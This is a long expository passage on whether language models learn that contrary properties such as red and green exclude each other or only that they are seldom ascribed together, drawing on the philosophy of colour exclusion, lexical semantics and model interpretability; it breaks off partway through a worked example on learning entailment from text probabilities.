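# Do language models represent that contrary properties exclude one another, or only that they are not used together?

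## Contrary properties, and properties that merely never occur together

Two properties are incompatible when nothing can have both in the same respect at the same time. The usual example in philosophy is red and green, since a surface that is red all over cannot also be green. Square and round are incompatible too. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn about colours and shapes largely from written text, and it is an open question what they learn from it about such pairs. A model might represent that red excludes green, or it might have learned only that people hardly ever call one thing both.

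The weaker lesson is a real alternative, because many properties never occur together even though they don't exclude each other. For example, no gold sphere a mile wide exists, and very probably none ever will, since it would need some 42 billion tonnes of gold, but nothing about gold or spheres makes one impossible. Philosophers debating what makes something a law of nature often contrast this sphere with a uranium one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* recounts. No uranium sphere is a mile wide either, but a uranium sphere of that size could never form, because uranium has a critical mass beyond which a chain reaction sets in.

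So the gold sphere merely never occurs, and the uranium sphere cannot occur given the physics of this world. Red and green seem to exclude each other more strictly still. Change the laws of physics as you like, and it remains hard to say what a surface both red and green all over would be. (Why this should be so is difficult to explain by logic alone, since neither word is the negation of the other.)

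If F and G are the two properties, we can write "nothing is both" as ¬∃x(Fx ∧ Gx), or "there is no x that is both F and G". "Nothing can be both" is ¬◇∃x(Fx ∧ Gx), where ◇ means "possibly". Both formulas are true of being red all over and being green all over, but only the first is true of being a gold sphere and being a mile wide.

### Kinds of opposition

Red and green are contraries because one thing cannot be both in the same respect at the same time, but it can be neither. "The door is neither red nor green" makes sense, since the door may be blue, but "The door is red all over and green all over" does not. Red and not red are contradictories because exactly one of a property and its absence must hold. "The door is neither red nor not red" makes no more sense than "The door is red and not red".

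The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction between contraries and contradictories to Aristotle. Each contrary entails the negation of the other, but the negation of one does not entail the other. If a door is red, it is not green, but a door that is not green may or may not be red. A model that infers "red" from "not green" has confused contraries with contradictories, and a model that cannot infer "not green" from "red" is missing the exclusion. Aristotle counted "sick" and "well" as contraries even though every person is one or the other. His reason was that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false, while "Socrates is not sick" is true.

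Red and green exclude one another as colours, and square and round do so as shapes. In *Logic* (1921), the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson called a general property, such as colour or shape, a determinable, and a specific way of having it, such as red or circular, a determinate. One test for this relation is that "To be red is to be coloured, in a specific way" is true, while "To be red is to be square, in a specific way" is nonsense. Johnson thought that red, green and yellow belong together because of a special kind of difference between them, not because they share some ingredient. Red and circular are merely different, whereas red and blue are "opponent" to one another, so on this view their exclusion is part of what makes them colours.

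Determinates exclude each other only at the same level of detail. Everything scarlet is also red, so a researcher who builds test sentences from a list of colour words needs to remove such pairs. Some determinables, unlike colour, allow two determinates at the same level to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives examples, including a sauce that is both sweet and sour and a bell whose tone combines a fundamental with several overtones. These exceptions provide a useful check, because a model that had learned the crude rule that nothing can have two values in one respect would wrongly rule out a sweet and sour sauce.

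Hot and cold are polar opposites, which are contraries that lie towards the two ends of a scale, with a middle region that neither covers. "The soup is neither hot nor cold, only lukewarm" makes sense, and so does "This soup is hotter than that one". Many contraries are not opposites in this way. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) gives blue and yellow as an example of words that are incompatible but are poor opposites, because nobody understands "blue" as the negation of "yellow" in particular.

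The same researchers asked online workers about roughly 1,500 pairs of opposites from a lexical database, using questions close to the tests above. When asked whether they would assume that something which is X is not Y, most workers said yes for 89 to 98 percent of the pairs, depending on the part of speech. When asked whether a thing that could be either must be one or the other, unusual circumstances aside, most said yes for 70 to 90 percent. The workers, who had no training in logic, also agreed with one another more about exclusion than about whether a middle case exists.

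Much of the research on models uses polar opposites because dictionaries conveniently list them. But antonyms are unusual among contraries in that they come in fixed pairs. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, found that the more common word of an antonym pair has, on average, only one antonym. Red, by contrast, is contrary to every other colour. A model could memorise that "hot" goes with "cold", but that would not help it recognise that red and turquoise are contraries.

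### All over, at one time, in the same respect

The claim that nothing is red and green is false without its qualifications. It needs "all over" because a flag with red and green stripes can correctly be called red and green. It needs "at one time" because a red ball that someone paints green on Tuesday is red on Monday and green on Wednesday. It needs "in the same respect" because the rubber beneath the paint is still red, so the ball is red in its material and green on its surface.

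Johnson preferred to treat each part of an extended thing as a distinct thing, so the flag's red stripe and green stripe are two subjects, and no one subject has both colours. This gives the same result, and it explains why the flag sentence is consistent, since the sentence mentions one flag but ascribes the colours to different pieces of cloth. A harder case, also in the encyclopedia's entry on determinables, is an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another. Here the respect in which the feather has a colour has to include the viewpoint. Aristotle anticipated such cases and left room in the law of non-contradiction for "any further specifications which might be added".

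The correct answer to "Can a ball be red and green?" is yes, because one part can be red and another green. Answering yes therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware that the colours exclude each other. A fair experiment needs to ask whether something can have both properties in the same part, at the same time and in the same respect.

### Words near each other, words in like places, and properties of one thing

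Text gives a model three kinds of facts about a pair of properties such as red and green, and these facts are easy to confuse.

Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other, regardless of what they describe. "The light went from red to green" and "Nothing is red and green all over" both count as co-occurrences of "red" and "green". Similarity of context is how similar the words around each one are, even when the two appear in different sentences. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ by one word. Joint ascription is how often speakers say that the same thing has both properties in the same respect.

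Linguists have long distinguished between words that occur together and words that occur in similar contexts. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, showed that counts of words appearing together capture which words combine, while counts of shared neighbours capture which words can substitute for each other. Sahlgren described substitution as a relation in which "the choice of one excludes the choice of another". This means that one word excludes another from the same place in a sentence, not that the properties they name are incompatible. In his example, "thirsty" could replace "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry", but a wolf can be both at once.

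In this report, two properties have disjoint usage if speakers never or hardly ever ascribe both to the same thing in the same respect. Contraries can have disjoint usage even when the words for them often occur together and in similar contexts, as corpus counts confirm antonyms do.

It is hard to count how often two words are applied to the same thing, because a program would have to work out what the words in each sentence refer to. Kruszewski and Baroni (2015), in *So similar and yet incompatible*, asked people to judge whether two words can refer to the same thing, animal or person. Ten raters scored each of 17,973 word pairs on a seven-point scale. "Dog" and "cat" are similar words but can't refer to the same animal, while "husband" and "hindrance" can refer to the same person despite having little in common. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.36 with a standard measure of how similar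 two words' contexts are, so similarity of context is a poor guide to whether two words can apply to the same thing.

However, these ratings are of what can happen in ordinary circumstances, so they don't fully separate things that never occur together from things that cannot. The researchers had planned to use bucket and chair as an obvious mismatch to catch careless raters, but dropped the pair when one participant pointed out that you can turn a bucket upside down and sit on it.

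Speakers almost never describe one ball as both gold and a mile wide, just as they almost never call one patch both red and green. Even a perfect count of how often speakers ascribe two properties to the same thing would therefore not distinguish properties that merely never occur together from properties that exclude each other.

### Two hypotheses about a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score for coming next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With three candidate words and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the words that actually come next in the training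 text. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, even an absurd continuation gets a probability above zero.

With that in hand, the two possibilities admit of a fairly exact statement. Let F and G be contraries.

In disjoint usage, the model gives low probability to text that ascribes both F and G to one thing in the same respect, and it has learned nothing else about how F and G are related.

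A model represents two properties, F and G, as incompatible if it infers that a thing is not G when told that it is F. Such a model makes this inference even for objects that are new to it and within suppositions, and it treats the combination of F and G as impossible rather than rare.

A model that represents red and green as incompatible will normally give low probability to "The patch was red all over and green all over", but so will a model that represents only that the two are not used together. The low probability therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. Evidence that a model represents incompatibility has to come from behavior that the lack of co-occurrence alone would not explain.

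If a model is told that a ball is red and asked whether it is green, ordinary usage already makes "no" the likely answer, so that answer is little evidence that the model represents the two colours as exclusive. A made-up object provides a somewhat stronger test. If the text calls a "dax" red, the model has no data on what colours daxes are, but it might still answer correctly because of a general tendency not to pair "red" with "green".

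Suppositions separate the hypotheses better because they can override what usually happens. Suppose that snow were red all over. Texts usually describe snow as white, but within the supposition it is neither white nor green. Now suppose that a distant civilisation gathers the gold of several planets and casts it into a ball a mile wide. That story is coherent, but no coherent story can contain a surface that is red and green all over, unless the teller quietly changes the respect in which it is each colour, as with the feather. A model that represents both combinations as merely unheard-of should handle the two stories alike.

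Impossible and rare combinations are hard to tell apart in a language model because softmax never outputs a zero and some widely used kinds of test blur the distinction. For *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017) built a collection of 10,000 items in which four captions describe a scene and a further sentence fits the scene, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. Their instructions told workers to answer "no" when the sentence could "probably not" describe the scene. The researchers attributed 25 items in a sample of 100 to mutual exclusion. One of their examples pairs a woman working at a computer with a lady doing yoga, but one person could do both at once, however unlikely that is. A model can do well on items of this kind by tracking what seldom occurs together, so a high score is consistent with both hypotheses.

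Some researchers doubt on principle that word statistics could yield more than patterns of usage. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) hold that numerical representations of words capture only such patterns, whereas judgments of entailment rest on relations between meanings, such as opposition. Their system takes those relations from an outside database. This is a reasonable design, but its success does not settle whether a large model trained to predict text has learned to represent the relations by itself.

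A given model may not fit either hypothesis in every case. It could represent basic colours as excluding one another, but represent unusual shapes only as not being used together. Or it could infer "not green" from "red" but fail to distinguish impossible combinations of properties from unlikely ones.

### What there is to examine inside a model

Researchers can get evidence from a model's internal calculations as well as from its answers. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word position. The list is often thousands of numbers long. Later layers mix in information from earlier words, so "ball" has a different activation in "the red ball" than in "the green ball".

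An activation with a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept is read or written. Multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction, then adding the products, gives how far the activation lies along that direction. If a model has a direction for red, activations for red things should lie further along it than activations for blue ones.

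A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a label, such as "red", from a model's activations. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes for relations such as synonymy and antonymy across the layers of three models. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

Features are the components of an activation that respond to identifiable concepts. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each activation as a sum of a few entries from it. If an entry is active almost only on passages about red things, researchers label it "red". The label is their interpretation of those passages, and a different sample of text can change it.

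## Why logic alone does not explain that red excludes green

"Nothing is both red and not red" is true because of what "not" means. "Nothing is both red and green all over" also seems to have no possible counterexamples, but "green" doesn't mean "not red", so that explanation doesn't apply. Philosophers call this the colour exclusion problem. They disagree about what the exclusion consists in, and so about what someone would have to grasp to understand it.

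The problem comes from the early work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tried in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) to explain all necessity by logic. He held that every meaningful statement consists of elementary propositions, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A truth table lists each possible combination of true and false for the parts, one per row, and gives the resulting truth value of the whole. A statement that is true in every row, such as "p or not p", is a tautology, and one that is false in every row, such as "p and not p", is a contradiction.

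### Four premises

Wittgenstein accepted the following four claims about necessity and colour.

1. All necessity is logical. Only tautologies are necessarily true, and only contradictions are impossible.
2. Elementary propositions are independent. The truth of one settles nothing about the truth of another, so two of them allow four combinations and ten of them allow 1,024.
3. One point in the visual field cannot be red and green at the same time.
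4. "This is red and this is green" does not have the visible form "p and not p".

If all impossibility is contradiction, and a point cannot be both red and green, "This is red and this is green" must be a contradiction. But elementary propositions are independent, so no two of them can contradict each other. "This is red" and "This is green" are therefore not elementary, even though they look simple, and a full analysis would have to find some p that one asserts and the other denies. The four claims are consistent only if such an analysis exists.

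"This is blue" is not equivalent to "This is not red", because a green patch is not red either, as Ometiţă (2017) points out in *Logic and Phenomenology*. So we can't explain the contradiction between "This is red" and "This is blue" by treating the second as the negation of the first.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by arguing that a surface can be red and green all over at once. Roberts's *Color relationalism, ordinary illusion, and color incompatibility* examines the view, popularised by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, that colours are relations between objects and perceivers. On this view, a surface might be red all over for one viewer and green all over for another at the same time. But it still seems impossible for the surface to be red and green all over for the same viewer in the same circumstances, and this narrower impossibility also needs explaining.

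Other philosophers deny that all necessity is logical. As Ometiţă recounts, the Vienna philosopher Moritz Schlick took Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, to treat sentences such as "This cannot be of two colours" as substantial knowledge we have independently of experience. Schlick replied in 1930 that they are mere tautologies and credited Wittgenstein with the proof, although Wittgenstein had by then withdrawn his solution.

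### Remark 6.3751 and Ramsey's objection

Wittgenstein's original solution is in section 6.3751 of the *Tractatus*. In the Ludwig Wittgenstein Project's translation, he calls the presence of two colours at one place "logically impossible, for it is excluded by the logical structure of colour". He compares this with physics, where a particle cannot have two velocities at once, which means that it cannot be in two places at once, and so that particles in different places at one time cannot be identical. He then draws the consequence that a conjunction of elementary propositions is never a contradiction, whereas the assertion that a point has two colours at once is one.

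Wittgenstein did not write out the analysis. The obvious way to do so is to take the comparison with physics literally and identify each colour with a kind of vibration. "This is red and green" would then mean that something vibrates in two ways at once, and so that a particle has two velocities at once.

In his 1923 review of the *Tractatus*, reprinted in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), Ramsey objected that this only moves the difficulty. Even if physicists have found out what we mean by "red", the impossibility of something being both red and green then rests on the necessary properties of space, time and matter. "The particle is here and the particle is there" does not have the form "p and not p", and neither did the sentence about colours.

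Ramsey doubted that anyone could reduce those properties to logic either, and gave an example about the order of events in time. If B comes between A and D, and C comes between B and D, then C must come between A and D. This seems necessary, but its form is "if p and q, then r", and the meanings of "if" and "and" don't rule out the case where p and q are true and r is false. Speaks (2007) writes in *Color incompatibility and predicates of degree* that we have at best replaced the exclusion of colours with the principle that things in different places are not identical, and that principle is still unexplained.

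He also argued that Wittgenstein could not appeal to experience. We have never seen a point that is both red and blue, but there was a time when Europeans had never seen a black swan. Wittgenstein thought that generalising from past cases has no logical basis, so unless it was a contradiction for a point to be both colours, he would have had no reason to rule out seeing one tomorrow.

Ramsey may have misread the second paragraph. Ometiţă notes that when Wittgenstein wrote of how the contradiction "presents itself in physics", he could have been introducing a parallel case rather than an analysis. But on that reading, Wittgenstein says in the *Tractatus* that colour statements must have an analysis and never gives one.

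### Wittgenstein's concession of 1929

Wittgenstein, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), tried to carry out the analysis and concluded that it can't be done. He considered properties that come in degrees, such as temperature, length, pitch and the brightness of a colour, where having one degree excludes having any other. If someone asks the temperature outside, hears "eighty degrees" and then asks "And is it ninety degrees?", the natural reply is "I told you it was eighty."

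He had once hoped to analyse such statements like a list of the contents of a pocket: "a penny, a shilling, two keys, and nothing else". "One unit of brightness" would mean "this unit, and no further one", and "two units" would mean "this unit and a further one". The two would explicitly contradict each other, because the first rules out the further unit that the second includes.

The plan fails when we try to write two units of brightness as a conjunction of statements about one unit each. Let E(b) mean that a thing E has one unit of brightness. Two units would then be E(b) and E(b), but repeating a statement adds nothing, so this still describes only one unit. If the units are instead different, b′ and b″, then two units would be E(b′) and E(b″). But we could then ask which of the two a thing with only one unit has, and Wittgenstein thought this question absurd.

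A defender of the plan could derive the contradiction by numbering the units, so that a thing with one unit has the first, but this requires propositions that are not elementary. Take the propositions "the brightness is at least one unit" and "the brightness is at least two units". "Exactly one" then means "at least one and not at least two", which contradicts "exactly two". But the second proposition entails the first, so the two are not independent, as elementary propositions must be.

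Wittgenstein therefore gave up the independence of elementary propositions. He now held that statements of degree cannot be analysed further, and that they may "exclude" one another although they cannot contradict one another. A place in the visual field can have only one colour at a given time, just as a chair has room for only one person. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" exclude each other because they put different people in the same seat.

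Wittgenstein used the truth table to distinguish this kind of exclusion from an ordinary contradiction. In an ordinary contradiction, the row in which both parts are true gives the value false. For red and blue at one place and time, he removed that row because it represents an impossible combination. He thought that a perfect notation would have rules to prevent anyone from writing such combinations. But he added that nobody could lay down those rules before completing the analysis of the phenomena, and that this analysis was not yet complete.

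### Deleting rows from the truth table

Silva (2016), in *On a Philosophical Motivation for Mutilating Truth Tables*, turns the removal of truth-table rows into a general method, in which different deletions correspond to different kinds of opposition. He points out that the problem extends beyond colour. A table can't be both three and four metres long, and a refrigerator can't be set to both 15 and 16 degrees. The statements in each pair exclude each other but aren't contradictories, since both can be false. A table may be neither three nor four metres long.

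| First statement | Second statement | Contraries | Subcontraries | Contradictories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | deleted | kept | deleted |
| true | false | kept | kept | kept |
| false | true | kept | kept | kept |
| false | false | kept | deleted | deleted |

Subcontraries are statements that can both be true but cannot both be false, such as "This is not red" and "This is not green". As the table shows, contradictories cannot both be true, like contraries, and cannot both be false, like subcontraries.

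The method describes the exclusion accurately but doesn't explain it. We must already know that red and green exclude each other to know which row to delete, and Silva accepts that we need to know the rules of each system, such as colour or length, case by case. We could also delete the row in which a sphere is both gold and a mile wide. The resulting table would look the same as the one for red and green, even though such a sphere merely happens not to exist.

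Silva takes the deletion to mean that "This is red and blue" is nonsense, not merely false. But we understand the sentence well enough to reject it, and to say that nothing is red and blue all over. In a 1929 manuscript that Silva quotes, Wittgenstein himself admits to a feeling that such a sentence has a sense, "even if a degenerate one", and puts Ramsey's name beside the thought.

### Building colours from independent parts

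The philosopher Sarah Moss argued in *Solving the Color Incompatibility Problem* (2012) that Wittgenstein need not have conceded. Colour statements can be combinations of independent propositions, as long as none of those propositions stands for a colour on its own. Suppose, for example, that a patch must be red, green, blue or yellow, and let p and q be two elementary propositions about it.

| | q is true | q is false |
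|---|---|---|
| **p is true** | red | green |
| **p is false** | blue | yellow |

"The patch is red" now means "p and q", and "The patch is green" means "p and not q". Their conjunction contains "q and not q", which is an ordinary contradiction. Any other two colours also contradict each other, because any two cells of the table differ in p, in q or in both. Yet p and q are independent, since all four combinations are possible. Three such propositions can distinguish eight colours, and twenty can distinguish more than a million.

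This removes the argument that no such analysis could exist, but it is much more doubtful that our colour words actually have one. If p means "red or green" and q means "red or blue", which is the natural reading, then p and q together imply only that a patch is red or that it is both green and blue. To conclude that it is red, we have to assume that nothing is both green and blue, which is the kind of exclusion we wanted to explain. So p and q need some content that doesn't depend on the colour words, and it is unclear what that would be.

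The choice of analysis is also arbitrary. Four colours can be placed in the four cells in 24 ways, and each yields the contradictions equally well. With only three colours, one cell would be left over. We would either have to split a colour in two to fill it, or we would have to forbid that combination, which would make p and q dependent again. Silva objects on historical grounds that solutions of this sort pass over much of what Wittgenstein wrote about the problem after 1929.

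### Whether the exclusion lies in "all over"

"Nothing is both a bachelor and married" becomes a logical truth once we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". Philosophers have tried to treat colour sentences in the same way by finding "not red" somewhere in the meaning of "blue". Knowles (2023), in *Is Colour incompatibility analytic?*, suggests that the exclusion may instead come from qualifications such as "all over" or "uniformly". Without them the colours are compatible, since a striped flag can be both red and blue.

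The exclusion might come from the meaning of "all over". Suppose "blue all over" means "blue somewhere, and no other colour anywhere". Then a thing that is "blue all over and also red" both has no colour besides blue and has one, which is a contradiction even though "blue" itself contains no negation.

Linguists have a similar account of sentences without the qualification. *Summative predicates* (Paille, 2024) starts from Harnish and Levinson's proposal about why "The flag is green" normally means that all of it is green. On this proposal, "green" by itself means only "green in some part", and the sentence gets its stronger meaning by ruling out the other colours: the flag is green somewhere, not white anywhere, not red anywhere, and so on. "The flag is green" then contradicts "The flag is red" because the first includes "not red anywhere".

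These accounts explain why some sentences conflict, but they leave open whether the same part of a thing could be both red and green. If "green" means only "green in some part", its meaning doesn't prevent that part from also being red. And adding a phrase like "no other" produces a contradiction even when the properties are compatible. "Sweet, with no other taste, and also sour" contradicts itself, but a sauce can be sweet and sour in every drop. The added phrase alone therefore can't explain why red excludes green when sweet doesn't exclude sour.

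Brian Kierland argues that "Nothing is both red and green all over" must be either analytic (true by virtue of its words' meanings) or contingent. If the meaning of "red" allows a red thing to be green as well, he concludes, then something could be both. A philosopher who finds no hidden negation in the colour words or in qualifications such as "all over" must either accept the surprising conclusion that something could be red and green all over, or reject Kierland's claim that the sentence is either analytic or contingent.

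### One place for one colour

*Logic Science and Engineering in Wittgenstein's Tractatus* (Hay, 2025) names colour exclusion as one of two reasons why readers usually deem the logic of the *Tractatus* irreparably flawed. *Wittgenstein on Colour Exclusion* (Lugg, 2015) argues instead that the first paragraph of 6.3751 already contains the answer to the colour problem. Colour has a logical structure, which Lugg compares to a space. Each speck in the visual field corresponds to one point in this space, just as each city has one latitude and one longitude, so a speck cannot be both red and green.

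Lugg, in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950* (2025), puts this in mathematical notation. "This point is green" becomes c(p) = g, where the function c returns the colour of point p. A function returns only one value for each input, so if c(p) = g and c(p) = r, then g = r. But green and red are different colours, so this is a contradiction.

The derivation is valid, but a function has by definition only one value for each input, so anyone who treats colour as a function and writes c(p) has already assumed that a point has only one colour. Lugg would reply that Wittgenstein was describing how we think and talk about colour, and that our system of colour concepts determines what we can sensibly say. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a wider notion of logic than truth tables provide. Lugg accepts that there is no guarantee that "A is red and A is green" can be turned into a formal contradiction,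 and claims only that Wittgenstein could have had something of the kind in mind.

Part of Lugg's case is historical. Bertrand Russell, who wrote the introduction to the *Tractatus* and criticised the book freely, did not discuss 6.3751 there. Ramsey visited Wittgenstein some months after writing his review and seems not to have pressed the objection again; in 1927 he wrote that a "defective analysis" hides the contradiction in "This is both blue and red". This is some evidence that the remark once seemed more plausible than it does now, but silence is weak support for an argument, and Ramsey did not supply an analysis that would reveal the contradiction.

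We can keep the idea of one place with many possible values without accepting the *Tractatus*. It fits Johnson's view that red and green exclude each other as determinates of one determinable, colour. Wittgenstein came close to this in a remark from December 1929 that Silva quotes. He observed that when we measure an object with a ruler, we apply all the marks at once, so if we know that the object reaches the tenth mark, we also know that it does not reach the eleventh. The statements about its length form a system, and we compare the whole system with the object.

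But the appeal to determinables risks being circular. If red and green are colours partly because they exclude each other, as Johnson thought, we can't explain the exclusion by saying that both are colours. The logician Arthur Prior thought that the difference between two colours had no further explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we can say of red and blue only that their colours differ, or that one is red and the other blue.

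Tastes, smells and sounds are harder to assign to single places. A room can smell of both coffee and smoke, and lemonade tastes both sweet and sour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* explains, a trained listener can hear the separate pitches in a musical chord, and the chord does not sound like a single pitch somewhere between them. By contrast, red and green light falling on the same spot can look exactly like pure yellow light, and nobody can see the red and the green in it. According to the encyclopedia, it remains an open question what makes different tastes, or different pitches, determinates of one determinable.

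One could answer that taste has several places rather than one. Lemonade has a degree of sweetness and a degree of sourness, so it can be both sweet and sour, but it can't be both very sweet and only slightly sweet in the same sip. This answer preserves the idea and agrees with what Wittgenstein had written about degrees. However, it requires us to find out how many places each family of properties has, and we can't learn that just from English having one word, "taste", for the whole family.

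### Starting from incompatibility

The accounts so far have tried to derive exclusion from negation, from the meaning of some phrase, or from the structure of colour. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), the American philosopher Robert Brandom instead takes incompatibility as basic and uses it to explain what follows from what.

He describes it in terms of speakers' commitments and entitlements (Richter, 2020, *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*). People who make a claim commit themselves to it, which includes being responsible for justifying it if someone asks. They are entitled to the claim if they have good enough reasons for it. Someone who claims that a figure is a rectangle is also committed to the claim that it is a polygon. A colourful sunrise entitles a sailor to predict a storm but doesn't commit him to that prediction, and a rising barometer can take the entitlement away.

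Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Someone who asserts both that a wall is red all over and that it is green all over is committed to both claims but can't be entitled to both. Brandom requires that if one claim is incompatible with another, the second is also incompatible with the first, and that adding further claims never removes an incompatibility. For example, if "The patch is blue" is incompatible with "The patch is red", it is also incompatible with "The patch is red and triangular".

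We can then define "p entails q" to mean that everything incompatible with claim q is also incompatible with claim p. As an example, we can compare each of three claims about a patch, "scarlet all over", "red all over" and "coloured", with three other claims.

| | green all over | crimson all over | colourless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **scarlet all over** | incompatible | incompatible | incompatible |
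| **red all over** | incompatible | compatible | incompatible |
| **coloured** | compatible | compatible | incompatible |

Whatever rules out being coloured also rules out being scarlet, so "scarlet" entails "coloured". The table gives one example, being colourless, and being a number or a smell are others. "Coloured" does not entail "scarlet", because "green all over" is incompatible with "scarlet all over" but compatible with "coloured". By the same test, "scarlet" entails "red", but "red" does not entail "scarlet", since a crimson patch is red but not scarlet. The test does not require us to analyse scarlet as a colour plus some further ingredient, an analysis Johnson and Prior thought impossible.

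Brandom also uses incompatibility to explain negation, starting from exclusions that speakers already recognise. "Not red" is the weakest claim incompatible with "red", so every other claim incompatible with "red" entails it. "Green all over" is one of these claims, so it entails "not red". Wittgenstein had worked in the opposite direction, looking for a "not" inside the colour words to explain why they exclude each other.

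Some incompatibilities involve more than two claims, so a list of incompatible pairs would leave them out. Blackberries are red before they ripen, so "This is a blackberry" is compatible with "This is red" and with "This is ripe", but not with both together.

One could object that Brandom assumes what we wanted to know. He explains what speakers are doing when they treat red and green as incompatible, but not why they treat them that way. The earlier attempts may have failed because there is nothing more basic to find, in which case this is no defect. But if there is something more basic, such as the structure of our colour vision, his account leaves it out.

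A more serious worry is that speakers may refuse entitlement for many reasons. Someone who has said that a sphere is solid gold will not easily persuade others that it is also a mile wide. If that were enough for incompatibility, the account would confuse what never happens with what cannot happen. Brandom answers that incompatibility must also hold under supposition. If my first pet, which was a fish, had been a donkey, it would have been a mammal. Likewise, if this green wall had been red all over, it would not have been green. But if this mile-wide asteroid had been solid gold, it could still have been a mile wide, so the two properties are compatible.

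### Three forms a grasp of exclusion could take

These accounts suggest different things to look for in anyone, or anything, that grasps that red excludes green.

If Moss is right that colours can be combinations of simpler propositions, grasping the exclusion would involve a hidden negation. Some component would be present in red and absent from green, or the reverse, and the two would conflict because nothing can both have and lack the same component. Knowles's suggestion and the linguists' proposal also point to a negation, but in the understanding of "all over", or in the step from "partly green" to "green and no other colour". In that case, someone could fully understand the word "green" but grasp the exclusion only when interpreting whole sentences.

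Lugg's function and Johnson's determinables suggest a single slot that can take many values. A thing's colour would be one entry in a record of it, so writing in "green" would replace "red". Red would not need its own rule excluding green. The exclusion would come from the record having only one space for colour, with separate spaces for shape, sweetness and sourness. Silva's deleted rows describe the result, that the record never contains both colours, but they don't show whether a slot is responsible.

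On Brandom's account, one would look for a rule of inference by checking whether the model readily infers "It is not green" from "It is red all over" and withdraws either color claim when it accepts the other. How the model stores red and green would not matter, as long as it draws the right inferences about imagined cases as well as the actual world.

A new colour word would help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a chemist makes a pigment of a colour nobody has seen and calls it "vel". Someone with a single slot for colour could conclude that a vel wall is not red, green or turquoise as soon as they heard that vel is a colour. Someone who relies on a separate rule for each pair of colours would have to learn the new rules first, though a general rule covering all colours would work as well as the slot. Someone who builds colours from simpler components would first have to work out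 which components vel has, because until then they would have nothing that red could contradict.

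## Whether text alone can teach that two properties exclude each other

A model can grasp exclusion in any of these forms only if its training can teach it to, and there is a simple argument that training on text cannot do this.

1. Training on text shows a model only what people have written.
2. People hardly ever describe one thing as red and green all over, or one sphere as solid gold and a mile wide, and their silence fits both an impossible combination and one that merely never comes up.
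3. So nothing in the training favours treating red and green as incompatible over treating them as properties that people don't ascribe together.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well.

Training shows a model almost nothing except what people have written, but chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes how people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ranks. When a person marks down "The ball is red all over and green all over", this provides evidence that the answer is bad, which the sentence's absence from the training text could not provide. But the same person would also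 mark down "There is a gold sphere a mile wide" because it is false. The rankings record only which answers people preferred, so they don't distinguish impossible sentences from merely false ones.

The claim about silence is also plausible, at least for texts that report how things are, but it applies to people too. People have seen many surfaces that were not both red and green all over, but nobody has observed that a surface cannot be. One could reply that human colour vision teaches us that the two colours exclude each other, while a model that has only read about colours lacks that evidence.

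Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A learner can draw on much more in text than the absence of one combination of properties, and it might favour one hypothesis without evidence for it.

### Recovering entailment from what people bother to write

The most developed reply to the argument starts from how people order their sentences. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to go on with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. So a model that predicts continuations well has to track which sentences conflict and which are redundant. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a theorem, proved by Merrill and others in 2022, that the probabilities of texts alone are enough to determine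 whether one sentence entails another.

The theorem needs strong assumptions about speakers. Each speaker has some situation in mind, says only what is true of it, prefers sentences that tell the listener more, and avoids long or complicated ones. The researchers call such speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described principles of this kind for conversation. If a speaker has already said x and has situation w in mind, the probability that y comes next is

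p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)),

where i is the information that y gives the listener and c is its cost. The theorem also assumes an ideal model, which gives every text exactly the probability it has among texts by such speakers.

If xy is the text in which y follows x, and $ marks the end of a text, the score for a pair of sentences is

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

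The first two terms compare continuing with y after x to stopping after x. The last two make the same comparison for repeating y after y, where the repetition certainly adds nothing. The score is zero if y is exactly as redundant after x as after itself, which is always the case when x entails y.

Suppose people describe tiles that are red, green or blue, and either round or square, with all six kinds equally common. The possible sentences are "It is red", "It is green", "It is blue", "It is not green", "It is round" and "It is square", and saying any of them takes the same effort as stopping. A false sentence has weight 0, a true one that adds nothing has weight 1, and a true one that halves the remaining possibilities has weight 4.

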